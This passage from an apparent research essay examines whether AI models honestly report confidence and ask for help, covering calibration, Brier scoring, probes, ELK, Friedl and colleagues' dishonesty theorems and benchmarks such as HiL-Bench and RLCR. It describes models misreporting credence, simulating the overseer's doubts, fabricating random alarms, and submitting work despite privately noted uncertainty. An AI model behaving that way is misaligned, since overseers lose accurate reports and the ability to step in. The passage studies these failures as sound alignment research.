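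The Brier score is a better guide than calibration for deciding when to ask, but it doesn't test honesty because its formula doesn't include the model's credence. The overconfident model gets the same score for writing 0.72 on its hard actions whether its credence is 0.72, which would make it honest but mistaken, or 0.42, which would make it dishonest. A model with a credence of 0.72 that wrote 0.42 would get the best score in the table by misreporting what it believed.

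An overseer with good records of past statements and their results can partly correct for either fault, for example by reading "0.72" as "0.42". The correction works as long as the relation between statements and results stays the same. That relation may change on tasks whose results the overseer never learns.

A model could also be well calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs, as Lin and colleagues point out. Suppose experienced engineers correctly put the chance of success at 80% for changes that touch refunds. A model that writes "80%" because such engineers would write it gives an accurate number. But the report is dishonest if the model has spotted a bug in this particular change and its own credence is 30%, whereas the same report would be honest if the model had treated the engineers' figure as evidence and come to believe it.

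Lin and colleagues tried to rule out imitation by testing GPT-3 on arithmetic, where it was so much worse than people that copying human hedges wouldn't have made it well calibrated. They trained it to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other kinds of question, such as naming any prime below 208. On questions with several right answers, the average squared error of its stated confidence was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence carried over from training. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153). They thought a model that was well calibrated on such diverse questions was unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence.

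The experiment is decent evidence that GPT-3 wasn't copying people, but weaker evidence that its reports were honest. Each training label was GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer like "10 × 10 = 100" could therefore get a low label, because GPT-3 failed most two-digit multiplications. If GPT-3 was highly confident in that answer, the training taught it to report less confidence than it had.

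### When a signal counts as the model's own confidence

All these verdicts assume that the model has a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that this is plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive. A probe can often predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true, but they point out that it could do so even if the activations encoded something like a desire, as long as the desire tended to accompany the truth. If a model has no credences, its stated confidence has nothing to match, so calling the report honest or dishonest makes no sense.

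The usual ways of measuring a model's credences have problems. One is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" a probability of 0.2. Users can change a setting called *temperature*, T, which raises the odds between the answers to the power 1/T. The model answers "yes" 80% of the time at T = 1, 94% at T = 0.5, and 67% at T = 2, though its beliefs presumably don't change with the setting. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the natural choice, but they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies match a credence even at that temperature. Using the probabilities of single words raises another problem, because they apply to pieces of text, while a credence applies to a claim.

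Researchers can offer people bets, or pay them according to how accurate their forecasts are. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that this works for a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and alter everything inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation that functions as a belief. They propose four conditions for one, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

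Suppose the probe in the payment example, which gave 0.75 where the model wrote 0.97, has predicted success well on earlier changes, but nobody knows whether the model uses what the probe detects. The 0.75 could then be a good forecast without being close to the model's credence.

*Accuracy* requires the decoded values to be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. The probe seems to meet this requirement, but other properties can coincide with the truth on any particular set of examples. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that classified true and false sentences with high accuracy, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Probes for confidence can have the same fault. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would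 disagree, and looked for the earliest layer at which the prediction worked. In 9 of 11 tests of factual recall, the probe at that layer did no better than a simple classifier that used only the words of the question.

A probe trained on results also mismeasures the credence of an overconfident model. If the overconfident model in the earlier table is honest, its credence is 0.72 for hard actions that succeed 42% of the time. A good probe trained on successes and failures would give 0.42 for them. That is a better forecast than the model's, but an overseer who took it for the model's credence would conclude that an honest model was lying. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs, and hope to find systematically false ones once a method works for the true ones.

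*Coherence* requires the decoded values to obey the laws of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when only the wording changes. If the model's credence that the change will work is 0.75, its credence that the change will fail should be 0.25, and its credence that the change will work and also speed up payments can't be above 0.75. The decoding method has to give values for combined claims too. Many probes for success give only one number per task, so researchers can't test them for coherence.

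Passing the test wouldn't show that a signal represents the model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein note that many other things are coherent, such as what most Westerners believe. In the payment example, the overseer's probabilities could also be coherent, so a coherent signal inside the model could come from its simulation of the overseer.

*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein present this as a practical condition, because without it a model might still track the truth piecemeal, but people couldn't read its beliefs about a new subject. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence against uniformity in current models. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern of activations that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. An overseer needs a demanding kind of uniformity because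 the probe has to learn from changes with known results and then work on changes whose results nobody can check.

The *use* condition requires the model to rely on the representation, as a person relies on a belief, when it generates text. A signal can meet the other conditions but fail this one, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Similarly, a nurse may be able to predict the course of an illness from a patient's colour, even though the colour isn't the patient's opinion about the illness.

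Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* describes such a test on Gemma 3 27B, which could answer multiple-choice questions or abstain. The researchers took the average difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations on new questions. The strongest push towards low confidence led the model to abstain on 66.5% of the questions, and the strongest push towards high confidence led it to abstain on 7.0%.

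That is strong evidence that something in the activations controls abstention, but it is less clear whether it is a credence. To select the 50 answers, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. Their direction therefore already included the model's tendency to abstain, and adding it could have changed that tendency without changing any estimate of being right. They calculated that 67% of the effect occurred through a shift in confidence, but this figure has the same weakness because their measure of the shift also subtracts the probability of abstaining.

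Kumaran found that in two Gemma models, the activations just after an answer already contained information about whether the model would later keep that answer. The directions that encoded this decision were nearly perpendicular to those that encoded whether the answer was right. So a signal that predicts correctness well may have little effect on whether the model asks, and the signal that drives the decision may predict correctness much less well. Neither signal would fit the conditions for a credence very well.

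A model can also use a credence without asking for help. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that more accurate beliefs would help a model deceive as much as tell the truth, so it is hard to test whether a model uses a credence without knowing the model's goal. The payment model might respond to a low credence by running more tests, or by describing the change in more reassuring terms. If researchers altered the representation of that credence and looked only at how often the model asked for help, they could see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model had no such credence.

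The answer affects what the gap between 0.75 and 0.97 means. If the model uses the signal as its estimate of success, the stated confidence is dishonest. If it doesn't, the model may sincerely have a credence of 0.97 and have failed to use information in its activations. An overseer could still use the probe to decide when to step in. But a penalty for dishonesty would not correct the fault in the second case, and engineers would have to train the model to use that information.

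## Whether honest asking inherits the latent-knowledge problem

Suppose a model has a credence and uses it in its work. Developers who want the model to ask for help at the right moments will usually train it by rewarding good requests and penalising bad ones. There is a five-premise argument that this training runs into the same trouble as the vault.

1. Asking for help is safe only if the model asks whenever its own credence in success is below the threshold.
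2. Overseers cannot observe that credence.
3. Training therefore rewards the model for asking where overseers judge that it should ask.
4. In the training cases, a model that asks when it is unsure behaves just like a model that asks when the overseer would be unsure.
5. In use, their behaviour differs wherever the model knows more than the overseer.

If all five are true, a model can score perfectly in training and still fail to report the doubts its overseer most needs to know about.

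Premise 1 applies only if the model itself decides whether to ask. If ordinary code makes the decision from a separate estimate, the model's honesty matters much less. The condition in the premise is also necessary but not sufficient, because a model that faithfully follows a badly mistaken credence can still do damage.

Premise 2 has exceptions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents programming and database tasks that lacked essential information, and a tool for asking a human about it. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. Anyone who read the reasoning would have known about the doubt. But training can shape written reasoning too, and a model may not write down every doubt it has.

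The same experiments support premise 5. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An overseer who has read the request but not done the work would presumably miss many of the gaps too.

### A thousand cases

Premises 3 and 4 are easier to judge with numbers. Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 changes to a payment system. In 100 of them, a failing test, an ambiguous instruction or something similar would make a careful overseer doubtful, and the model has the same doubts. A direct translator, which asks when it is itself doubtful, asks in those 100 cases and acts in the other 900. A human simulator, which asks when the overseer would be doubtful, does the same and gets identical marks.

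The developers then put the model to work on 1,000 harder changes.

| Who would be worried | Cases | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and overseer | 80 | asks | asks |
| Only the model | 50 | asks | acts |
| Only the overseer | 20 | acts | asks |
| Nobody | 850 | acts | acts |
| Total questions | | 130 | 100 |

The human simulator misses the 50 cases that only the model is unsure about. It still asks 100 questions in every 1,000 cases, as it did in training, so an overseer tracking the rate would notice no change. The direct translator's rate rises from 100 to 130, which might look like a fault.

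Suppose the penalties are again 20 for an error and 1 for a question, and the model's credences are accurate, at 0.80 in the 50 cases and 0.99 in the 20 that worry only the overseer. The direct translator asks in the 50 cases, for a penalty of 50, and acts in the 20, for an expected penalty of 20 × 0.2 = 4, which makes 54. The human simulator acts in the 50 cases, where it should have asked, for an expected penalty of 50 × 4 = 200, and asks unnecessarily in the 20, for a penalty of 20, which makes 220. The other 930 cases come out the same for both.

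Now suppose the overseer keeps grading requests while the model is in use. To the overseer, all 100 of the human simulator's questions look sensible, and it seems to have missed nothing. The direct translator asks 130 questions, 50 of which look pointless to the overseer, and fails to ask in 20 cases where the overseer would have wanted a question. For the direct translator, 62% of questions seem warranted, and it asked about 80% of the cases that worry the overseer. Combining these two shares into an F1 score gives the direct translator 0.70, while the human simulator gets 1. Further training on these grades would teach an honest model to stop asking in the 50 cases where its questions look pointless.

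### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues prove one theorem about evaluators who make mistakes during training and another about evaluators who make them only afterwards. In one of their examples, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct, and later encounters code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

In their formal model, an evaluator forms a best guess about the right answer from the evidence it has. The agent's reward is 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. The evaluator is sincere and has an accurate model of the world, so it goes wrong only because it lacks information. An agent is *robustly capable* on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*. This term broadens "human simulator"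 to include simulators of automatic graders.

Theorem 5.1 concerns *learnable mistakes*. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given what the agent observes,

the most probable verdict of the evaluator ≠ the most probable true answer.

An engineer who approves any tidy code makes learnable mistakes, because the agent can predict from the tidiness when the engineer will be wrong. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator's verdict, so the best policy is to give the probable verdict even where the probable truth is different, and a robustly capable agent follows the best policy. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that an agent this capable must also have a nearly accurate model of its environment, so it believes the true answer while giving the other one. If nobody could predict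 the evaluator's mistakes, an agent may still do best by being honest.

The theorem holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, if two conditions are met. The best policy must differ between some of the situations that could arise, and the decision must be what Friedl and colleagues call *unmediated*, meaning that the agent's answer doesn't affect its reward by changing something else in the environment.

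Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator that is always right in the training situations but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that it could produce any of them as far as the developers know, then the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. In training, the two answers are always the same, so the same policies are best for both goals. An agent that pursues the evaluator's answer everywhere does perfectly in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the wrong answer, scoring 1 on the goal it learned and 0 on the goal the developers wanted.

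### From answers to requests for help

Neither theorem is about confidence. Friedl and colleagues explicitly set aside reports of credence and study agents that assert "The sun is shining!" instead of giving sunshine a probability of 0.6. So it is unclear how much of the mathematics applies to asking for help.

The argument behind Theorem 5.2 carries over almost unchanged. It rests on a lemma about any two goals with the same best policies in training and clearly different ones elsewhere. "Ask if your own credence is below 0.95" and "ask if the overseer's would be" can be such a pair. They are even easier to confuse than two assertions, because the two credences only have to fall on the same side of the threshold. If the model's credence in a training case is 0.60 and the overseer's would be 0.90, the model asks under either rule. If the developers had graded the credence instead of the decision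 to ask, the disagreement might have shown.

Theorem 5.1 applies only partly, because asking for help is a mediated decision. If the model asks, the overseer takes over the payment change and different code goes live. The model still has an incentive to match the overseer's verdict, since a reward that depends only on that verdict is highest when it does. But Richens and Everitt's result no longer guarantees that the model privately knows better, so a human simulator might be confused instead of dishonest. Friedl and colleagues mention that Ceriscioli and Mohan partially extend the result to mediated decisions. Theorem 5.2 doesn't have this weakness, because its proof only needs a misleading agent to exist, and one exists either way.

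An encouraging result gets lost in the move. For capable and well-informed agents, honest answers and true answers coincide, so developers who reward true answers also reward honest ones. "Well-informed" has a strict meaning here, though. The agent's observations must settle the answer with probability 1, apart from cases that never occur. An agent in that position with an accurate model of the world would have no doubt left to report. Asking for help matters when the observations leave the outcome open, and there the result is silent. (Proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster most for stating its actual credence, can fill this gap if somebody learns the outcome.)

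### Whether training is indifferent

Theorem 5.2 depends mainly on the assumption that the developers' training strategy is indifferent. If they had good reason to think that gradient descent favours direct translators, their strategy would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

The truth may be easier for a model to learn than its teachers' mistakes, since neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* connects this tendency to experiments by Burns and colleagues, who trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models became more accurate than their labels, but they still copied some of the mistakes. Models are especially likely to copy systematic errors, such as rewarding agreement with the user, because a simple rule reproduces them.

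Simplicity seems to favour honesty more in asking than in the vault example. A model with a usable credence can decide whether to ask by doing little more than comparing it with a threshold, while a human simulator also has to work out what a reviewer would notice. But a language model may already have a good model of reviewers, because it has read a lot of text by people explaining what worries them. A crude rule such as "ask about untidy code" may be simpler than either approach. Nobody has shown which of the three gradient descent tends to produce.

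Many machine-learning researchers also hope that a model that learns honesty early will keep it, because each later update is small. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 competition proposals, describes how this could fail. A model may develop a new method of prediction alongside its old one. Connecting the new method to an honest reporter could take more complexity than simulating a human. The model could then end up honest about only some of what it knows. For example, the payment model might learn early to ask when it expects a test to fail. Later it might learn to foresee failures from patterns across thousands of other programs, without linking those predictions to its questions. It would then ask about some of the 50 cases and go ahead without asking in the others.

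Developers could try to make training favor an honest reporter over a human simulator. A human simulator always gives the same answer to situations that look the same to a person, so several entrants to the competition proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state.

The centre's counterexample is a reporter that randomises. It works out how probable a person would find each possible world after seeing the video. It then picks a world at random according to those probabilities, using the predictor's internal state as the random seed, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary from case to case and depend on the internal state, as the reward requires, but they have no useful connection to what happened to the diamond. The centre had already published this counterexample, so it gave the best of these proposals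 honourable mentions but no prizes.

The same trick would work for requests for help. In the example, 900 of the 1,000 cases in use don't worry the overseer. Suppose the overseer would give each of them a 3% chance of failure. A randomising model would raise an alarm in about 27 of them, and on average only one or two of those alarms would be among the 50 that deserve one. The model would appear to have doubts of its own. An overseer who investigated the alarms carefully could find that most were baseless, but only by learning the truth about cases that the overseer cannot normally judge.

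### When the outcome comes to light

So far the overseer's opinion has been the only source of feedback. In the payment example, though, developers also use customers' complaints to learn when the model should have asked.

This is a serious objection to premise 3. In the example, a model that acts in all 50 doubtful cases will cause about 10 failures. If each failure leads to a penalty, a model that uses its own doubts will do better than one that uses the overseer's, so gradient descent will tend to favor it. Better instruments can also make a fact observable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers could only infer its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Overseers might similarly get better tests or run a change on a copy of the payment system.

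However, outcomes can only reveal cases where the model acted when it should have asked. When it asks, the overseer takes over, and nobody finds out whether the model would have succeeded alone. In the example, this applies to all 130 of the direct translator's questions. To learn which questions were unnecessary, developers would have to let the model finish some of the changes it asked about in a safe copy.

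Some failures also never come to light. If the new code occasionally refunds a customer twice, few customers will complain. A model trained on the complaints log can learn to predict complaints instead of failures, and the two predictions agree as long as every failure in training causes a complaint. The log then serves as the overseer, and Theorem 5.2 applies to it too. If the training data include double refunds that the log records as successes, and the model can recognise them, the log's mistakes are learnable, and training rewards the model for predicting complaints instead of failures.

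The objection therefore removes the problem wherever failures reliably become visible, and probably makes it much smaller for most software and business tasks. It does little to solve the vault example. The theorems leave open how well honesty learned on visible failures extends to invisible ones, and only experiments can settle that question.

### One bit, on the side of caution

Another reason for optimism is that the overseer needs only one bit of information, whether the model should ask or act, and a model can lean towards asking. For example, if a model overstates its confidence by a constant amount, a higher confidence threshold for acting corrects for it.

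More caution doesn't make up for a model that reports the overseer's doubts instead of its own. The overseer can't distinguish the 50 cases that only the model doubts from the 850 that nobody doubts, so a more cautious human simulator would still have no basis for singling out the 50. Asking at random in half of the 900 cases would take 450 questions and catch about 25 of the 50. Asking in all 900 would catch all 50 and reduce losses on them by 150, but if the model has a 0.99 chance of success in each of the other 850, asking about those would add 680 to the losses. Caution helps if the model applies it to its own doubt, and whether the model does that is the question at issue.

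Developers can also add caution from outside the agent. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) describes an oversight layer for agents that have already learned to seek support. The layer holds the rate of missed support, where an agent needed support but went without it, at a level the user chooses. To do that, it presumably needs some evidence of when support was missed, so it should work best where outcomes become known.

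Even a truthful request is useless if the overseer doesn't believe it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, imagines a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the load will probably fall. The human operator can't read the sensors and gives a hazard of this kind a probability of 0.30. The action is worth −840 if the shelf is hazardous and +430 if it is sound, so from the operator's point of view it is worth

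0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49.

The value is positive, so the operator would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking would lose 100 without changing the operator's decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and it topples the stack. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the operator would stop it when it asked. Tong calculates that this understanding would gain an average of 96 per decision over never asking, after allowing for the robot's uncertainty about what the operator values. Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from accidents and the robot's pattern of questions.

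The 50 cases in the payment example are of the same kind. Suppose the overseer sees tidy code and passing tests in each request and tells the model to go ahead. The loss per case is then 1 for the question plus 4 in expected errors, or 250 in total, compared with 200 if the model had stayed silent. An honest model does worse than a human simulator on these cases if its overseer won't take its word. One bit is enough only when the overseer trusts it more than their own inspection, and that trust is hard to build when the overseer can't check the requests.

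### What "success" means

Christiano and colleagues worry most about *ontology mismatch*, in which the AI's picture of the world contains nothing that corresponds to a human concept. They consider a method that finds the best possible model of the world for people to adopt. In the worst case, this model doesn't include "diamond" or "robber", and people who adopted it could no longer say whether the diamond was safe. An AI's report of its own uncertainty seems to avoid this difficulty, because "I am 80% sure" is a statement about the AI itself and doesn't require translating between atoms and diamonds.

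A credence is always about a particular claim, so a report of 0.80 is useful to the overseer only if the model and the overseer mean the same thing by "this change will succeed". A model that has learned from test results may take success to mean that the tests pass. It could then be 97% sure of success, say so honestly and go ahead, while being only 80% sure that refunds will work. Its answer would be truthful, but to a different question from the one the overseer meant to ask. Training wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding if the tests had covered everything that mattered in the training cases.

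Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables, so they don't address this problem. They wonder what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in the answerer's model of the world.

The objection still has some force, because the model has to translate only one concept instead of its whole picture of the world. The concept may be simple, as when success means that a program returns a sorted list. For a payment system, success includes each customer getting the right amount once, nobody's data leaking and the accounts balancing. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model understands a question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. Today's language models can probably do that for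 refunds. It is harder to make the model decide whether to ask based on this understanding rather than on the narrower notion of success that earned it rewards.

### Why better feedback runs in a circle

To fix the 50 missed cases, overseers could include similar cases in training and reward the model for asking, but they would first have to recognise those cases. Any case they could recognise would worry them too, so a human simulator would already ask about it. Feedback can teach a model to reveal doubts its overseers don't share only if the overseers can tell when such a doubt is justified.

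As in the vault example, better tools let overseers recognise more cases, but not all of them. If automated reviewers helped the overseers recognise 30 of the 50 cases and developers trained on cases like those, both the direct translator and the human simulator would ask about those 30, but they would still behave differently on the remaining 20.

Trinh and colleagues give a concrete example of such training. Human annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks and recorded every gap in a registry. Some gaps were plain omissions. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" in motor races did not define "quick". A language model stood in for the human helper. If a question matched a gap in the registry, it supplied the missing information. Otherwise, it replied "irrelevant question". The researchers then trained a model with 32 billion parameters,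 giving it a reward of 0.3 for each question that matched a registered gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, they added a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

On new tasks, the trained model asked better questions, found more of the gaps and completed more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software engineering, and vice versa, although these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve by itself, rather than learning rules of thumb for one subject.

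The transfer is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, that a model learns nothing from such feedback except which questions suit which kind of task. It is weaker evidence of honesty. People had planted and checked every gap in both subjects, and all the gaps had to meet the same seven criteria, including having a single clear resolution. If a human simulator had learned to ask where an annotator would plant a gap, it would transfer from databases to software just as well. The 50 cases depend on transfer from gaps that people can recognise to gaps that they can't, which no test built on a registry of known gaps can measure. The reward also discourages this transfer, because a model that asked about a real problem the annotators had overlooked would match nothing in the registry and lose 0.1. Such problems were probably rare, because the researchers checked that models could usually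 solve the tasks once they had the registered information.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes an attempt to avoid this circularity. The developers tell the model in each training prompt how good its evaluator is, rather than presenting flawed feedback as correct. When the model is in use, they tell it that the evaluator is ideal and hope it will behave accordingly. In one experiment, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting it and s for accepting it, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 to imitate evaluators who like agreement to different degrees. Each prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was.

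When the prompt then described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a description that never occurred in training, the model wrongly accepted answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without the descriptions and 47.6% with shuffled descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six learned to respond strongly to the description and three stayed about as sycophantic as before.

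This is a promising result for a small experiment, but the circularity was easier to escape here than it would be for the payment model. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer still earned more reward than accepting it, so part of the training rewarded the truth. The researchers also knew each evaluator's exact bias and could write it down. Overseers who don't know what they are missing can only ask the model to imagine someone who misses nothing.

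The Alignment Research Center had considered this kind of proposal in its competition. Suppose developers train a model on the judgements of increasingly careful overseers, numbered 1 to N, and tell it the overseer's number each time. They then ask for the judgement of an overseer far beyond N. The simplest way for the model to do well in training may be to learn how the developers produce the data for each number. It may then answer badly when given a number that the process could never produce, for example by treating the number as a mistake. Similarly, a payment model that reads "your overseer misses nothing" might ask according to its own credence, or it might behave like the most careful human reviewer it encountered in training.

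### Harm without doubt

Even completely honest reports of doubt would not cover cases in which the model is confident. In the vault example, the predictor may be 99% sure that a plan will end with a fake on the pedestal and a camera that still shows a diamond. If its developers have taught it to ask for help when it is unsure, it has no reason to ask here.

Asking whenever the probability of success falls below a threshold handles this case better than asking when the model feels unsure, provided that success means what the owners mean by it. The predictor gives the diamond a 0.01 probability of being safe, far below a threshold of 0.95, so it should ask. But many measures of uncertainty treat 0.01 and 0.99 alike. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), is 0.0099 for both. A model that is certain of disaster will also tend to give the same prediction every time, so an overseer looking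 for hesitation or disagreement between repeated answers would find neither.

To benefit from the cost-based rule, the owners need an honest answer to "How likely is it that the diamond will be safe?" This is the original question about the vault, asked as a probability. A training method that solved ELK for probabilities would therefore also make the model's requests for help honest, if the model acted on its own answers. A method that only made models admit when they were unsure would not solve ELK, because it would miss plans that the model clearly foresees will turn out badly.

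In these cases, a request for help has to warn the operator about something the AI already knows, as the request from Tong's robot does when the robot knows that the shelf is hazardous. A payment model that knew its change would refund some customers twice would need to give a similar warning, and training it to ask when it is unsure would give it no practice in doing so.

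## Training stated confidence against known outcomes

When failures come to light, as they do for most refunds, developers can have the model state its chance of success in advance and score that number against the result. They then don't have to rely on an overseer's opinion of the model's doubts. In such cases, this is a good answer to the argument that asking for help runs into the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

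### Why an honest number scores best

The Brier score can serve as a penalty on each report. If the model states a confidence of q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the action succeeds and q² when it fails. For a model with a credence of p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. A model that minimises its expected penalty therefore reports its credence. At a credence of 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reporting 0.95 adds 0.25² = 0.0625, for a total of 0.2725, and reporting 0.45 adds the same amount.

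A score with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Some reasonable-looking scores lack it. Suppose the penalty were the unsquared distance between the report and the outcome. At a credence of 0.7, an honest report would have an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a claim of certainty would have an expected penalty of 0.30. Training on this score would teach a model to claim certainty whenever it thought success more likely than failure.

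Friedl and colleagues make a similar point about plain assertions. If a football referee earns a reward for every call that an infallible video review confirms, his best policy is to call whatever he thinks most likely, even though some of his calls will be wrong. Under the Brier score, the best policy is likewise to report the credence one actually holds.

The derivation treats the credence as fixed and lets the model choose its report, whereas gradient descent changes the model to improve its actual scores, which depend on how often actions succeed. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.72 that each hard action will succeed, but only 42% of them do. Given its credence, the model expects a report of 0.72 to score best, but over many actions that report has an average penalty of 0.33, compared with 0.24 for a report of 0.42. Training will push the report towards 0.42. If the credence moves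 too, the model becomes both accurate and honest, but if only the report moves, the model has learned to state a number it doesn't believe. In both cases the overseer gets more accurate reports on these actions, but a model that has merely learned to subtract 0.30 may give badly wrong reports on another kind of task.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

This kind of training can work only if a model has some idea of when it is right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked language models whether an answer was "true" or "false" and used the probability of the reply as a measure of confidence, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, these estimates improved with model size.

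Lin, Hilton and Evans presented their GPT-3 result as relevant to the Alignment Research Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge. They thought that training GPT-3 to state its confidence had connected its output to information it already had. The original model was poorly calibrated, but when they reduced its internal representations of questions and its answers to two dimensions, the right and wrong answers separated reasonably well. They also found that the trained model wasn't just repeating its token probabilities or relying on simple cues such as the size of the numbers. They call the evidence tentative, and like a successful probe, it doesn't show that the trained model used the information.

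Instead of an average success rate for each type of problem, which Lin and her co-authors used, Damani and colleagues train on the outcome of each individual answer. Their starting point is the usual way of training models to reason, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a model that declines to answer earns no more than one that is wrong. Damani and colleagues cite a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues from 2025 that training for reasoning often makes models worse at declining questions they should not answer. Their own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier penalty:

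reward = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. At a stated confidence of 0.95, a correct answer earns 0.9975 and a wrong one earns −0.9025. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.05 earns −0.0025.

With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward removes this loophole. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct receives p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it always does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. For example, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right receives 0.49 on average, while a deliberate mistake receives 0.

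The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it cannot replace the Brier score here. It penalises a report by −log of the probability assigned to what happened, and this penalty has no upper limit. In the same formula, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the deliberate mistake would receive a higher reward.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining two passages of text. Damani and colleagues removed one passage from a third of the training questions and both from another third, so the model often had reason to doubt its answer. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer.

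The table compares this training with the usual kind. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. It resembles reliability without the squaring. *Ranking* is the probability that a correct answer received a higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.50 is no better than chance. The other subjects are six sets of questions on trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

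| | No extra training | Reward for correctness | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: ranking | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other subjects: accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other subjects: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other subjects: ranking | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After the usual training, the model's calibration error and Brier score on HotpotQA both equal its error rate, 37%. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer would get the same figures, and its confidence would be useless for deciding when to ask.

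RLCR fixed this and lost less than one point of accuracy. The trained model's calibration error was low, at 0.03, but its Brier score was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.235 it would have scored by stating "62%" every time. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

The results on other subjects matter more for ELK because no one had scored the model's confidence on them. The ranking was almost as good on these subjects. The calibration error rose to 0.21, half the untrained model's error but larger than the overstatement of 0.17 in the payment example. Damani and colleagues concede that the error on new subjects is often high in absolute terms.

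They also checked whether the reports were coherent. When a question has only one right answer, the model's confidence in its possible answers should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 1, but on other subjects they exceeded it. Coherence is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for a belief, and the trained reports were less coherent on questions outside those scored in training.

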